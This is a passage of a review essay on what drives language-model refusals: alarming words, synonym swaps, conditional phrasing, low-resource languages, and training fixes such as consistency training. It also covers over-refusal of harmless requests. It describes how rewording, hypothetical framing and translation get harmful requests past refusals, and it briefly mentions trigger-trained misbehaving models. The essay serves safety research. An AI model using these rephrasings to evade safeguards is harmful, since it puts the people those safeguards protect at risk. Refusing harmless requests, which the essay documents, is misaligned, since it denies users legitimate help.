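The researchers call this the model's "fear" of the word. A score of 1 means that the word moves the state by one standard deviation of the differences among the Hard-1K prompts. The middle 80% of words score between −0.43 and 0.15. "Bomb" is at the 97th percentile and "gun" at the 98th. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes score higher, while many of the lowest-scoring words describe a style of writing. When they calculated the scores separately from two halves of the prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

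To check whether these reliable scores also predict what a model does, the researchers tested 40 words from across the range on 64 prompts not used in the scoring. Qwen3.5-4B refused these prompts about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% of the table lowered refusals by 16.5 points, and words from the top 1% raised them by 36.7. The correlation between score and change in refusal was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

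The tables differ a good deal between models, with correlations to the Qwen3.5-4B table ranging from 0.36 to 0.76, although 60 words are in the top 1% of all eight tables. A list of alarming words made for one model would therefore work better for some models than for others.

Appending a word is a poor test of invariance because it can change the request. In one experiment, researchers added high-scoring words to ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A person might also be unsure what was being asked if a gardening question ended with an obscene word.

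### Replacing the word

A synonym swap comes closer to keeping the request the same. Zhang and colleagues took harmless Hard-1K prompts that a model refuses and deleted each word in turn to find the one that moved the model's state furthest towards refusal. They then replaced that word in the original prompt with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a word that had almost no effect on the state changed refusals by at most 2 points.

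The inert swap serves the same purpose as the neutral paraphrase that Yang and colleagues recommend. It shows that editing a word is not enough to lower refusals. It also rules out a statistical artefact. Because the researchers chose prompts that models had refused, some refusal rates might have fallen on a second try without an edit. In that case, they should also have fallen after the inert swap.

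In a second experiment, the researchers used each model's table to choose which word to replace. Another model proposed up to ten synonyms without harmful associations, and the researchers substituted either the lowest-scoring synonym or a random one.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Fall with lowest-scoring synonym | Fall with random synonym | Fall after inert swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
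| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.6 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.3 | 20.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.3 | 21.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.5 | 18.7 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.6 | 17.0 | 3.3 |

The falls in refusals are in percentage points. A random synonym lowered refusals by between two thirds and nine tenths as much as the lowest-scoring one. Choosing by score lowered them by a further 2 to 8 points, and this difference was statistically significant in only three of the seven models on which the researchers confirmed their method. Most of the effect comes from removing the alarming word. Replacing a word also lowered refusals on harmful prompts in every model, though a separate judge model rated the responses as at most slightly more harmful.

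The weak point of these experiments is that the new word may not mean the same as the old one. No person checked this. Zhang and colleagues instead asked two other models whether each edited prompt still made the original request. In the second experiment, the stricter judge accepted only 33% of the swaps and the more lenient one 53%. They accepted far more of the inert swaps, at least 81% in every run. This is unsurprising, since a word's association with harm is often part of its meaning. For example, someone who asks how to "remove" wasps rather than "kill" them may want them alive.

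The effect was smaller when the researchers kept only the swaps that both judges accepted. Refusals then fell by 2 to 16 points in the first experiment and by 5 to 20 in the second, while inert swaps changed refusals by no more than 4 points. These figures are better estimates of the effect of wording alone, though people might also reject some of the remaining pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used only English prompts and tested no closed models. The assistants most people use are closed and probably have far more than 27 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model was no less sensitive to the swap than the 4-billion-parameter one, so there is no sign that size alone removes the problem. Anyone with access to a closed model could repeat the swaps, because they require only its responses, although computing the scores requires its hidden states.

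### Rarity or association with harm

A word's frequency and its association with harm can vary independently. Common words can be alarming ("gun") or harmless ("garden"), and rare words can be alarming (the name of an obscure poison) or harmless ("vespiary", meaning a wasp nest). If refusals depend on association, a model should refuse both versions of the wasp-nest question equally often. If they depend on frequency, the "vespiary" version should get a different refusal rate, although nothing in it is alarming.

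Zhang and colleagues designed their swaps to change a word's associations, and required the synonyms to be free of harmful ones. They didn't report whether the synonyms were rarer or more common than the words they replaced. They took the inert words from a limited frequency range, but this controls only the frequency of the words they removed. If the harmless synonyms were mostly rarer, rarity could explain part of the fall in refusals.

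The paper relates the scores to frequency only once, in an appendix. A word's frequency, length and number of tokens together explained 17% of the variance in the scores, while its embedding, the list of numbers with which the model first represents it, explained 53%. This suggests that the scores depend mostly on what the word is and not on how common it is. However, frequency alone could account for most of the 17% or almost none of it, and the embedding may also carry information about frequency. The result also doesn't show whether rarer words score higher or lower.

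Another problem with the 17% is that it comes from a second table, which the researchers made by appending the words to ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refuses. This table tracks behaviour less well, with a correlation of 0.55 with the changes in refusal, compared with 0.92 for the main table. Some of its errors involve rare but harmless words. "Phytoplankton" scored high in it but left refusals unchanged when the researchers tested it. One word is weak evidence, but a frequency effect and an association effect would give different results for words of this kind.

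The word list also limits what either table can show. It includes whole words that the model reads as a single token, plus words from the 50,000 most frequent in English. It almost certainly leaves out "vespiary" and many other words that an ordinary reader would find rare.

### How harmless words become associated with refusal

Several training experiments suggest where the association comes from. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the same 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary ones, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests. One version of the responses began with a stock refusal and then explained the danger, while the other gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on the first version and 71% after training on the second. It complied with only 2–6% of harmful prompts in either case.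 The pretraining and the training requests were identical, so word frequency can't account for the 32-point difference.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that even harmless wording can become linked to refusal. For example, when a model is trained to refuse a request for help making a video with fake customer testimonials, it also learns to associate refusal with harmless phrases in the request, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these phrases refusal triggers. Many of them are very common, so this account doesn't predict that models will refuse rare wording more often.

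To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before safety training and 71.4% afterwards. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the remainders. The model refused 70.6% of the reworded versions when GPT-4o had to keep all the people, things and actions, 64.3% when it could drop one of them, and 45.4% when it could drop as many as it liked.

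Changing the words while keeping the content thus made less than a point of difference. The harmful words were already gone from these requests, so this result doesn't contradict the synonym swaps of Zhang and colleagues. The rewording is more like replacing an inert word, which also had little effect. Both results fit the view that a new word matters when it changes the association with harm. They don't settle whether rare words matter, because Xue and colleagues didn't ask for rare words or measure how common the new words were.

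Models may start refusing harmless requests as a normal result of learning to refuse harmful ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse one prompt also changes its response to others, and the size of the change depends on how similar the prompts are in the model's internal calculations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked harmful stayed highly similar in this sense throughout safety training. The chance of refusing even a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

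Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, measured how often a model refuses harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. They used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to refuse harmful requests. They then identified the words in 150 harmful prompts that most affected the model's refusals, and had GPT-4o write a harmless request around the same words for each prompt. The model refused 148 of the harmful prompts (98.67%) and 142 of the harmless ones (94.67%).

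The model still solved 91.8% of a set of hard maths problems, so it was not refusing everything. But the result is close to a worst case. Each harmless request could retain up to 15 sensitive tokens, whereas an ordinary harmless question may contain one. The model also refused unusually often, turning down an average of 74.3% of harmless prompts across three other tests, including XSTest. Liu and colleagues also drew on a collection in which many of the harmful prompts disguise their purpose, so a model may learn to refuse requests because they state a good purpose, as well as because they contain particular words.

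Their fix adds harmless requests of this kind, with good answers, to the training data, so that the words alone no longer predict whether the model should refuse. The refusal rate for harmless requests fell to 32.67%, while the rate for harmful ones barely changed, at 98%. The model had been trained on requests made by the same method, which could make the first figure look better than it should, but its average refusal rate on the three other tests fell similarly, from 74.3% to 31%.

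Xue and colleagues use a similar remedy with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. After safety training with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, by a count of stock refusal phrases. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 1%. On Hard-1K, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before any safety training. The model also complied with somewhat more of the harmful prompts.

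Models also respond to the context around a word. XSTest's harmless and harmful questions often share the word "kill", yet Zhang and colleagues found that, in their models' hidden states, a harmful question lay further along the refusal direction than a harmless one in 94% to 99.8% of pairs, depending on the model. When a model refuses a harmless question, it may have given the context too little weight.

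### Separating the two with a regression

Zhang and colleagues have released their word tables, so it is possible to separate frequency from association without running a model again. One would add three facts about each word to its score: its Zipf value, its length in letters and tokens, and an independent measure of its association with harm. A regression then estimates what each contributes when the others stay fixed:

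score = a + b × Zipf value + c × harm + d × (Zipf value × harm) + e × tokens + f × letters + error

The most important number is b. Harm is coded so that zero means no association, so b is the change in a harmless word's score when the word becomes ten times more common. If b is near zero and c is clearly positive, the scores reflect association and not frequency. If b is −0.1, a harmless word scores 0.1 higher for each tenfold drop in frequency, which would be noticeable in a table where the middle 80% of words span only 0.58. A positive d would mean that harm affects scores less in rare words, as it would if a model failed to recognize obscure dangerous terms.

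With more than 70,000 words, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. A more informative test would measure how much better the regression predicts the scores of unseen words when it includes the Zipf value. Repeating the analysis on the roughly 43,500 single-token words would remove token count as an explanation, and repeating it for all eight models would show whether the result holds across them.

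Measuring harm is the hard part. One possible measure is *WorryWords* (2024), in which more than a thousand people rated 44,450 English words from −3 (associated with calm) to 3 (associated with anxiety). These ratings don't depend on the model being tested, but they measure anxiety rather than harm. An exam or an illness can make people anxious without making a request dangerous, and many of the sexual terms at the top of the table may not make people anxious at all. A second measure could compare how often each word appears in harmful and harmless requests in publicly available safety-training data.

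If alarming words are rarer than average and the harm ratings miss some of what makes them alarming, the regression will attribute some of the effect of alarming wording to rarity. The result would be more convincing if the two measures agreed.

The regression would also be better evidence about appended words than about paraphrases, because a word's effect depends on the sentence around it. In the synonym experiment, the difference between the two words' scores did not predict how much a swap lowered refusals. How far the swap moved the hidden state in that prompt was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80. Even a clear result from the tables would therefore have to be confirmed on whole requests, for example with groups of harmless paraphrases that differ in how common their words are.

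## Refusals when a request takes an uncommon grammatical form

The same request can take different grammatical forms while using nearly the same words. "Tell me how to get rid of the wasp nest in my shed" is a command. "If someone had a wasp nest in their shed, how would they get rid of it?" is a conditional question. Both use everyday vocabulary, so rare words can't explain why a model would refuse one more often than the other. But the conditional form may be rare in the examples used to train the model to refuse.

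In August 2026, *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models' refusals depend on grammatical mood, meaning whether a request is phrased as a command, question or statement. The models were less reliable at refusing harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, and the paper traces this problem to post-training data.

### Eight versions of 200 requests

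The researchers started with JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all phrased as imperatives. They had a Llama model rewrite each request in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, a passive question, and active questions in the present, past and future tense. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two from each of eight families.

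They sampled ten answers to each harmful request and counted a failure if the model complied in any of them. They used WildGuard, a model trained to label such answers, to identify compliance. Its labels matched human labels on 91.7% of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliance, so the reported failure rates are probably a little low.

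All 16 models had their highest failure rate on the conditional. That rate exceeded the imperative's by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). Size didn't reliably help, since the larger model had the larger gap in three of the eight families. Chance alone is unlikely to make the same form the worst for all 16 models, although it can exaggerate a difference when the worst of several forms is picked for comparison.

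Counting a prompt as a failure if the model complies in any of ten answers makes small differences look large, as with Larsen's 20 tries per prompt. If a model complies with probability p each time, the failure rate is 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a rise in compliance from 1% to 10% per answer raises the failure rate from about 10% to 65%. In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model that the researchers studied separately, the worst-case increase was 60 points over ten answers but 24 points with greedy decoding. The 60-point figure is relevant to an attacker who keeps trying, and the 24-point figure to a person who asks once.

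### Does the model still recognize the harm?

A model might answer a harmful conditional because it misses the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. To distinguish the two, Klerings and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. They averaged the states over all the tokens in each prompt, then computed one average for harmful imperatives and one for harmless imperatives. The probe compares a new prompt with both:

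score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

A positive probe score means "harmful". The researchers built the probe from imperatives alone, but it was about 70% accurate on all eight forms. They conclude that the model's internal representation of harm stays stable when the grammar changes.

That is weak evidence, because guessing would give 50% and the models separate harmful from harmless requests much better than the probe does. Gemma-2 9B refused harmful imperatives 90% of the time and the related harmless ones 10% of the time, so its behaviour separates the two groups with 90% accuracy. The probe evidently misses much of the information the model uses. If a conditional disrupted only the information the probe misses, the probe's accuracy would stay the same.

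The probe may also be responding to vocabulary. Most of a request's nouns and verbs stay the same when its grammar changes, so a probe that detects suspicious words would do equally well on every form, whether or not the model had understood the request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful prompts often rely on such cues. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those they were trained on, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84–100%. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, the probes classified only 8–37% of the new prompts correctly.

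Klerings and colleagues gave their probe a harder task because their harmful and harmless prompts share topics and grammatical form, which removes some easy cues. This may be why their accuracy is lower. Running a word-counting classifier on the same prompts would show how much of the 70% accuracy comes from vocabulary.

Their figures for Gemma-2 2B are better evidence for their view. With greedy decoding, the model refused all 100 harmful imperatives and 76 of the harmful conditionals. It also refused 25 of the harmless imperatives but only 8 of the harmless conditionals. If refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one both count as correct, the model was right on 87.5% of imperatives and 84% of conditionals. It distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost as well when they were phrased as conditionals, but it was less inclined to refuse either kind. These results come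 from one small model, and the comparison doesn't show why it refused conditionals less often.

### Strengthening the signal for imperatives

Klerings and colleagues next looked for a link between grammar and refusal inside Gemma-2 2B. As in the word-level experiments, they measured refusal as movement along one direction in the hidden state. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state down into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. Another language model had already written a short description of each feature.

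The researchers calculated how much the refusal signal would increase if they strengthened each feature in the first five layers. They kept features whose activity differed between imperatives and conditionals, then read the descriptions of the leading candidates and chose those related to grammar or phrasing. The description of the most effective feature mentioned imperative verbs and commands.

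Adding this feature to the hidden state made the model refuse all 97 harmful non-imperative requests that it had answered before. Three random features, added at the same strength, produced refusals in 18% of cases. Similar features in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals.

The random control shows that disturbing the hidden state can't by itself account for the result, but not that grammar explains it. The researchers selected the imperative feature because it increases refusal, and they set its strength to maximize the refusal signal. They didn't select or tune the random features this way. A fairer control would be a feature that raises the refusal signal as much but has nothing to do with grammar.

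The descriptions of the other effective features also leave it unclear whether those features track only grammar. Two that respond to "how to" phrases turned 91% and 96% of harmful answers into refusals, but "how to" can appear in both questions and commands. These features may track whether someone wants instructions, which is part of a request's meaning as well as its grammar. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are only rough summaries.

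Weakening the imperative feature had less effect. The model stopped refusing 23% of harmful imperatives and gave harmful answers to only 8%. The model refused most harmful conditionals without any intervention, so Klerings and colleagues go too far when they call syntax a necessary condition for refusal. The imperative form is also not enough by itself to cause refusal, since three larger models refused at most 1% of everyday harmless requests in the imperative.

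### What a conditional asks for

The rewritten requests may not be true paraphrases. The researchers told the rewriting model to make the conditional version hypothetical as well. This hardly matters for the wasp nest request, but it can matter when the task is to write something. "Write a complaint to my landlord" is a request for a letter, whereas "If a tenant wanted to complain to a landlord, what would the letter say?" could be answered with a description of one. A question in the past tense may similarly be a question about history. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and checked the grammar by hand, but they don't report having independent readers compare the meanings.

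Developers consider a harmful answer a failure however the user phrased the question, and WildGuard counted only answers it classified as harmful. But a model may respond differently to a hypothetical question because the request really is different, and more exposure to conditionals wouldn't necessarily remove that difference in responses.

Grammatical form also affects the length of a request and the order in which information arrives. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a harmless task, where models followed instructions involving an exact count. One negative wording lowered compliance by about 21 points compared with a short positive one. Negation may not explain the whole drop, because a longer positive instruction also lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and a positive instruction that named its target later lowered it by 18.2. Conditionals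 tend to be longer than commands and often put the main question last, so comparing them with commands of similar length and order would be more informative.

Phrasing a request as a question instead of an imperative evidently doesn't weaken refusals in every model. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reworded 440 unsafe requests as questions and collected one answer to each from eight models. Six models complied less often with the questions, by 1 to 13 percentage points, and two complied 2 points more often. The largest falls were in older models that had complied with 35–68% of the original requests, so their rates had the most room to fall. By contrast, Klerings and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B answered 11 of 100 harmful present-tense questions and none of the imperatives.

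### How common each form is

Conditionals are common in ordinary English, so pretraining data must contain many of them. If scarcity causes the failures, it is more likely scarcity in the post-training data, as mismatched generalization would predict.

Klerings and colleagues examined the English prompts in the published post-training data of three model families and classified the last sentence of each as an imperative or a question. Imperatives made up 81–87% of prompts in Olmo-3's three training stages, 60–82% in Tulu-3's three, and 59% and 81% in Apertus's two. Between 96% and 97% of prompts were in the active voice.

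These figures show that imperatives dominate, but they don't include a count of conditionals, the form that caused the most failures. They also don't explain why statements cause so few failures. Gemma-2 2B refused 98 of 100 harmful statements, almost as many as imperatives. Contrary to expectation, the family with the fewest imperatives in its first stage, Apertus, includes the model with the largest gap, though three families are too few to establish a trend.

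In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples are more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data, a difference the overall figures don't show. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the commands in the remaining data outweigh this more even split.

People's requests may be moving away from explicit commands. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more often indirect or fragmentary. The largest change was a 14.9-point drop in the share of prompts that explicitly named the requested action. More than half the prompts in each sample continued an existing conversation, where earlier messages often make a fragment clear. Still, a safety test that contains only complete commands leaves out many of the ways people write to assistants.

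### Retraining with varied safety examples

A training experiment by Klerings and colleagues provides the most direct evidence about the data. They trained three versions of the base Llama-3.1-8B model on a tenth of the Tulu-3 data. The first was trained without safety examples, the second with safety examples that were all imperatives, and the third with safety examples in varied forms. In the last two, safety examples made up 1% of the training data, down from the original 10%, because a larger share caused more over-refusal.

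| Form of harmful request | No safety examples | Imperative safety examples | Varied safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

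The table gives failure rates over ten answers. With varied examples, failures on conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, which Klerings and colleagues describe as a reduction in the worst case. However, failures on imperatives rose from 0% to 23%, making imperatives the new worst case. This probably happened because the varied set contained fewer harmful imperatives while the ordinary training data still rewarded obeying commands. Adding varied examples without removing the imperative ones might avoid this increase.

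The experiment shows that the form of safety examples can strongly affect which requests a model refuses, but safety data cannot be the whole cause of the difference between forms. With no safety examples, the model already failed on 90% of conditionals and 38% of imperatives, a gap of 52 points. Imperative safety examples widened the gap to 85 points. A shortage of conditionals in the ordinary training data is unlikely to explain the original gap, because training a model mainly to obey imperatives should make it more willing to obey harmful ones. Differences in what the forms ask for could explain it better.

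It's also unclear how far the repair extends, because the same Llama model, following the same instructions, wrote both the varied training examples and the test requests. A stricter experiment would leave one form out of training and test whether the model refused it anyway. The retrained models kept their general abilities on four standard tests. Their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.7% to 62.9%. Those tests don't measure over-refusal, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests phrased as conditionals.

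This remedy can cause over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals in one tense. As the refusals grew to 30% of the training data, the share of borderline harmless requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 61%. Varying the wording of the refusals may help a little. Kim and Kim replaced a stock refusal with 15 different ones and found that models answered more harmless requests that looked harmful, though not as many as when the training responses contained only an explanation.

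The training method matters as well as the data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changes how a model computes a refusal internally. No method spread refusals across many components, kept them easy to correct with small edits and preserved the model's general ability all at the same time.

### When familiar phrasing makes models comply

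In another experiment, models complied more often with requests whose phrasing is common in post-training. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests and removed phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the phrases associated with greater compliance were more common in that data.

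Part of this difference may arise because the bare subject isn't a full request, so the model had no definite task. But after the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests in a single style, it also complied more with harmful requests in that style.

Both sets of results make sense if what matters is how common a form is among refused requests compared with answered ones. For a model that relied on form alone, Bayes' rule gives:

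odds of refusal for a form = overall odds of refusal × (form's share of refused requests ÷ form's share of answered requests)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that imperatives make up 90% of refused requests and 80% of answered ones, and questions make up the rest. Dividing the share of refused requests by the share of answered ones gives 1.125 for imperatives and 0.5 for questions, so the odds of refusal are 2.25 times as high for an imperative. Real models also respond to content, but the formula predicts the direction of several results. Safety examples written only as imperatives should strengthen refusals of imperatives most. Varying the form of the examples should strengthen refusals of other forms and weaken refusals of imperatives, as happened in the retraining experiment. Training on harmless examples in one style should weaken refusals in that style, as Xiao and colleagues found.

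The formula fits the released models less well. If questions are relatively more common in the safety data of Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 than in the rest of their data, those models should refuse questions more readily. The weaker fit may be because some of the safety examples are harmless requests with helpful answers. Counting refused and answered requests separately, and including conditionals, would test this explanation.

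As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues add 50 safety examples in the style of the new training data. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 10,000 requests for poems without safety examples, its compliance with harmful requests for poems rose by 39 percentage points. It rose by 17 points with safety examples in their original styles, and fell by 1.5 points with examples matched to the poem requests. With the matched examples, the model's answers to ordinary requests improved about as much as they did without safety examples.

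### Training for consistency

To match the safety data to every form, a developer must know which forms the model handles badly and what a good response to each would be. Consistency training needs only pairs of prompts that should get the same response. The model answers the version it already handles well, and training teaches it to respond to the other version the same way.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to treat a harmful request the same with or without surrounding text meant to get past its refusals. One trains the model to produce the same output for both prompts. The other trains it to have similar hidden states while reading the text that the prompts share.

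| Model | Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | XSTest harmless questions answered | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same output | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar hidden states | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same output | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
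| Gemma 3 27B | Similar hidden states | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Training on outputs stopped most of the harmful answers, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which imitate the style of harmful ones. The harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues chose training settings that favoured safety and added no examples of harmless requests that look harmful. They expect such examples to reduce the over-refusal but didn't test this. A reduction would fit the results of training on matched harmless requests.

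Training on outputs is also the more practical version for changes of grammar. Irpan and colleagues matched hidden states only over the final stretch of text that both prompts had in common, and a command and a conditional may share many words but few uninterrupted stretches.

Newer work tries to make the training carry over better to unfamiliar prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own answer to the altered prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain prompt, then scores each token:

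penalty = log(probability from the model in training) − log(probability from the frozen copy)

A token gets a high penalty if the model in training assigns it a much higher probability than the frozen copy does. If an altered prompt leads the model to begin a harmful answer, the frozen copy, which would refuse the plain prompt, gives that beginning a low probability. The model therefore learns from its own mistakes as well as from a fixed set of good answers.

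The new method worked about as well as ordinary training on outputs against attacks similar to those in training. The researchers then trained another model to find new attacks. After ordinary training, these attacks succeeded on about 12% of harmful requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B. After the new method, they succeeded on 0% and 1%. Both methods made a third model, gpt-oss-20b, about equally resistant to attacks, but the ordinary one caused much more over-refusal and reduced accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability. The new method preserved much more of that ability, but it also caused some over-refusal. In a separate experiment on safety warnings, Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless requests fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

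Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, come closest to testing whether consistency carries over to a paraphrase. They studied models previously trained to misbehave when a particular instruction was present. Training on outputs nearly eliminated the misbehaviour and also reduced it when the instruction was paraphrased. The methods that match internal states were less dependable. When users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, those methods made its replies sound more distressed, and they also weakened its refusals of harmful requests.

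None of these experiments trained a model on pairs that differ only in grammatical form, so their success with added text is only indirect evidence that consistency training would close the gap between imperatives and conditionals. Consistency training would also need a version of each request that the model already handles correctly. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could otherwise learn to be consistently unsafe. For the models in *Mood Matters*, the imperative could often serve as that version for harmful requests, but it would be a poor choice for harmless ones. Gemma-2 2B refused more of the harmless imperatives than of the harmless conditionals, so training it to copy its responses to imperatives would make it refuse more harmless conditionals.

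Measuring how often models refuse harmless requests requires a difficult enough test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refuse only 0.4–2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions but 15–45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer test. Separate filters can also block a request before the model answers. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would not change how many prompts the filter blocks.

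## Refusals across languages and registers

Translating a request changes every word and often the grammar. If rare wording weakens refusals, the effect should be clearest in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Early evidence fitted this. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 on the same 520 harmful requests in English and twelve other languages. It refused 99% of them in English and at least 81% in each of the eight languages with a large or moderate amount of text. In the four low-resource languages, it refused 5–45%.

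Many of the responses that weren't refusals were unhelpful. In two of the low-resource languages, about two thirds of responses neither refused nor answered. Instead, GPT-4 repeated itself, translated the request into English or misread it, for example by taking "script" to mean the script of a play rather than a short program. It gave on-topic answers to 16–53% of requests, depending on the language, and 35% on average. The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because it counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in any of the four languages.

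By May 2026, translation alone made much less difference. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in English and four low-resource African languages. With single requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%. Language affected how often models replied with nonsense but had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful answers (p = 0.089).

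That test could have missed a modest effect. It used only 47 requests, chosen from 314 because their translations scored well above average. Every model did have its lowest rate of harmful answers in English. Marx and Dunaiski also found a larger weakness in extended conversations, where the models gave harmful answers in 53–84% of cases even in English.

### Refusal rates by language in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave separate figures for seven languages in its card for Claude Opus 4.6:

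| Language | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |

Opus 4.6 did worst on harmful requests in English, which presumably has the most training text. It failed on 0.89% of them in English and 0.13% in Arabic, but it also refused about three times as many harmless requests in Arabic as in English. Languages with fewer failures on harmful requests tended to have more refusals of harmless ones, which suggests that the model is slightly more cautious in some languages and not better at telling the two kinds of request apart. An older model in the same card, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best in English on both measures. All these differences are small, and the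 card gives no error bars for individual languages.

None of the seven is a low-resource language. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same seven but combines their results. The model handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely without standing instructions and 99.53% with the instructions used in Anthropic's consumer app. Combined figures can hide a lower rate in one language, since six languages at 96% and one at 87% would also average about 94.7% if each had the same number of requests.

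Government institutes have tested a wider range of languages, but on older models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., January 2026) reports a joint test by institutes from several countries and the European Union. They ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and human annotators judged whether each response was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Models sometimes gave an acceptable response in English and an unacceptable one in Cantonese, but the reverse was equally common.

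Some models refuse more in low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused eight questions in Zulu, six in Swahili and about two in the other seven languages combined. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions in total, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, refusals were high in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, which have less text available than Hindi. But an older Mistral model refused 61.6% of prompts in Punjabi and 24.0% in Odia, so a shortage of text doesn't predict the refusal rate well.

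### What changes along with the language

In terms of frequency, changing the language can be an enormous change. Marx and Dunaiski put Swahili's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, at 0.0095%. If a model's training text had the same mix of languages, a word's frequency in the whole would follow from its frequency within Swahili:

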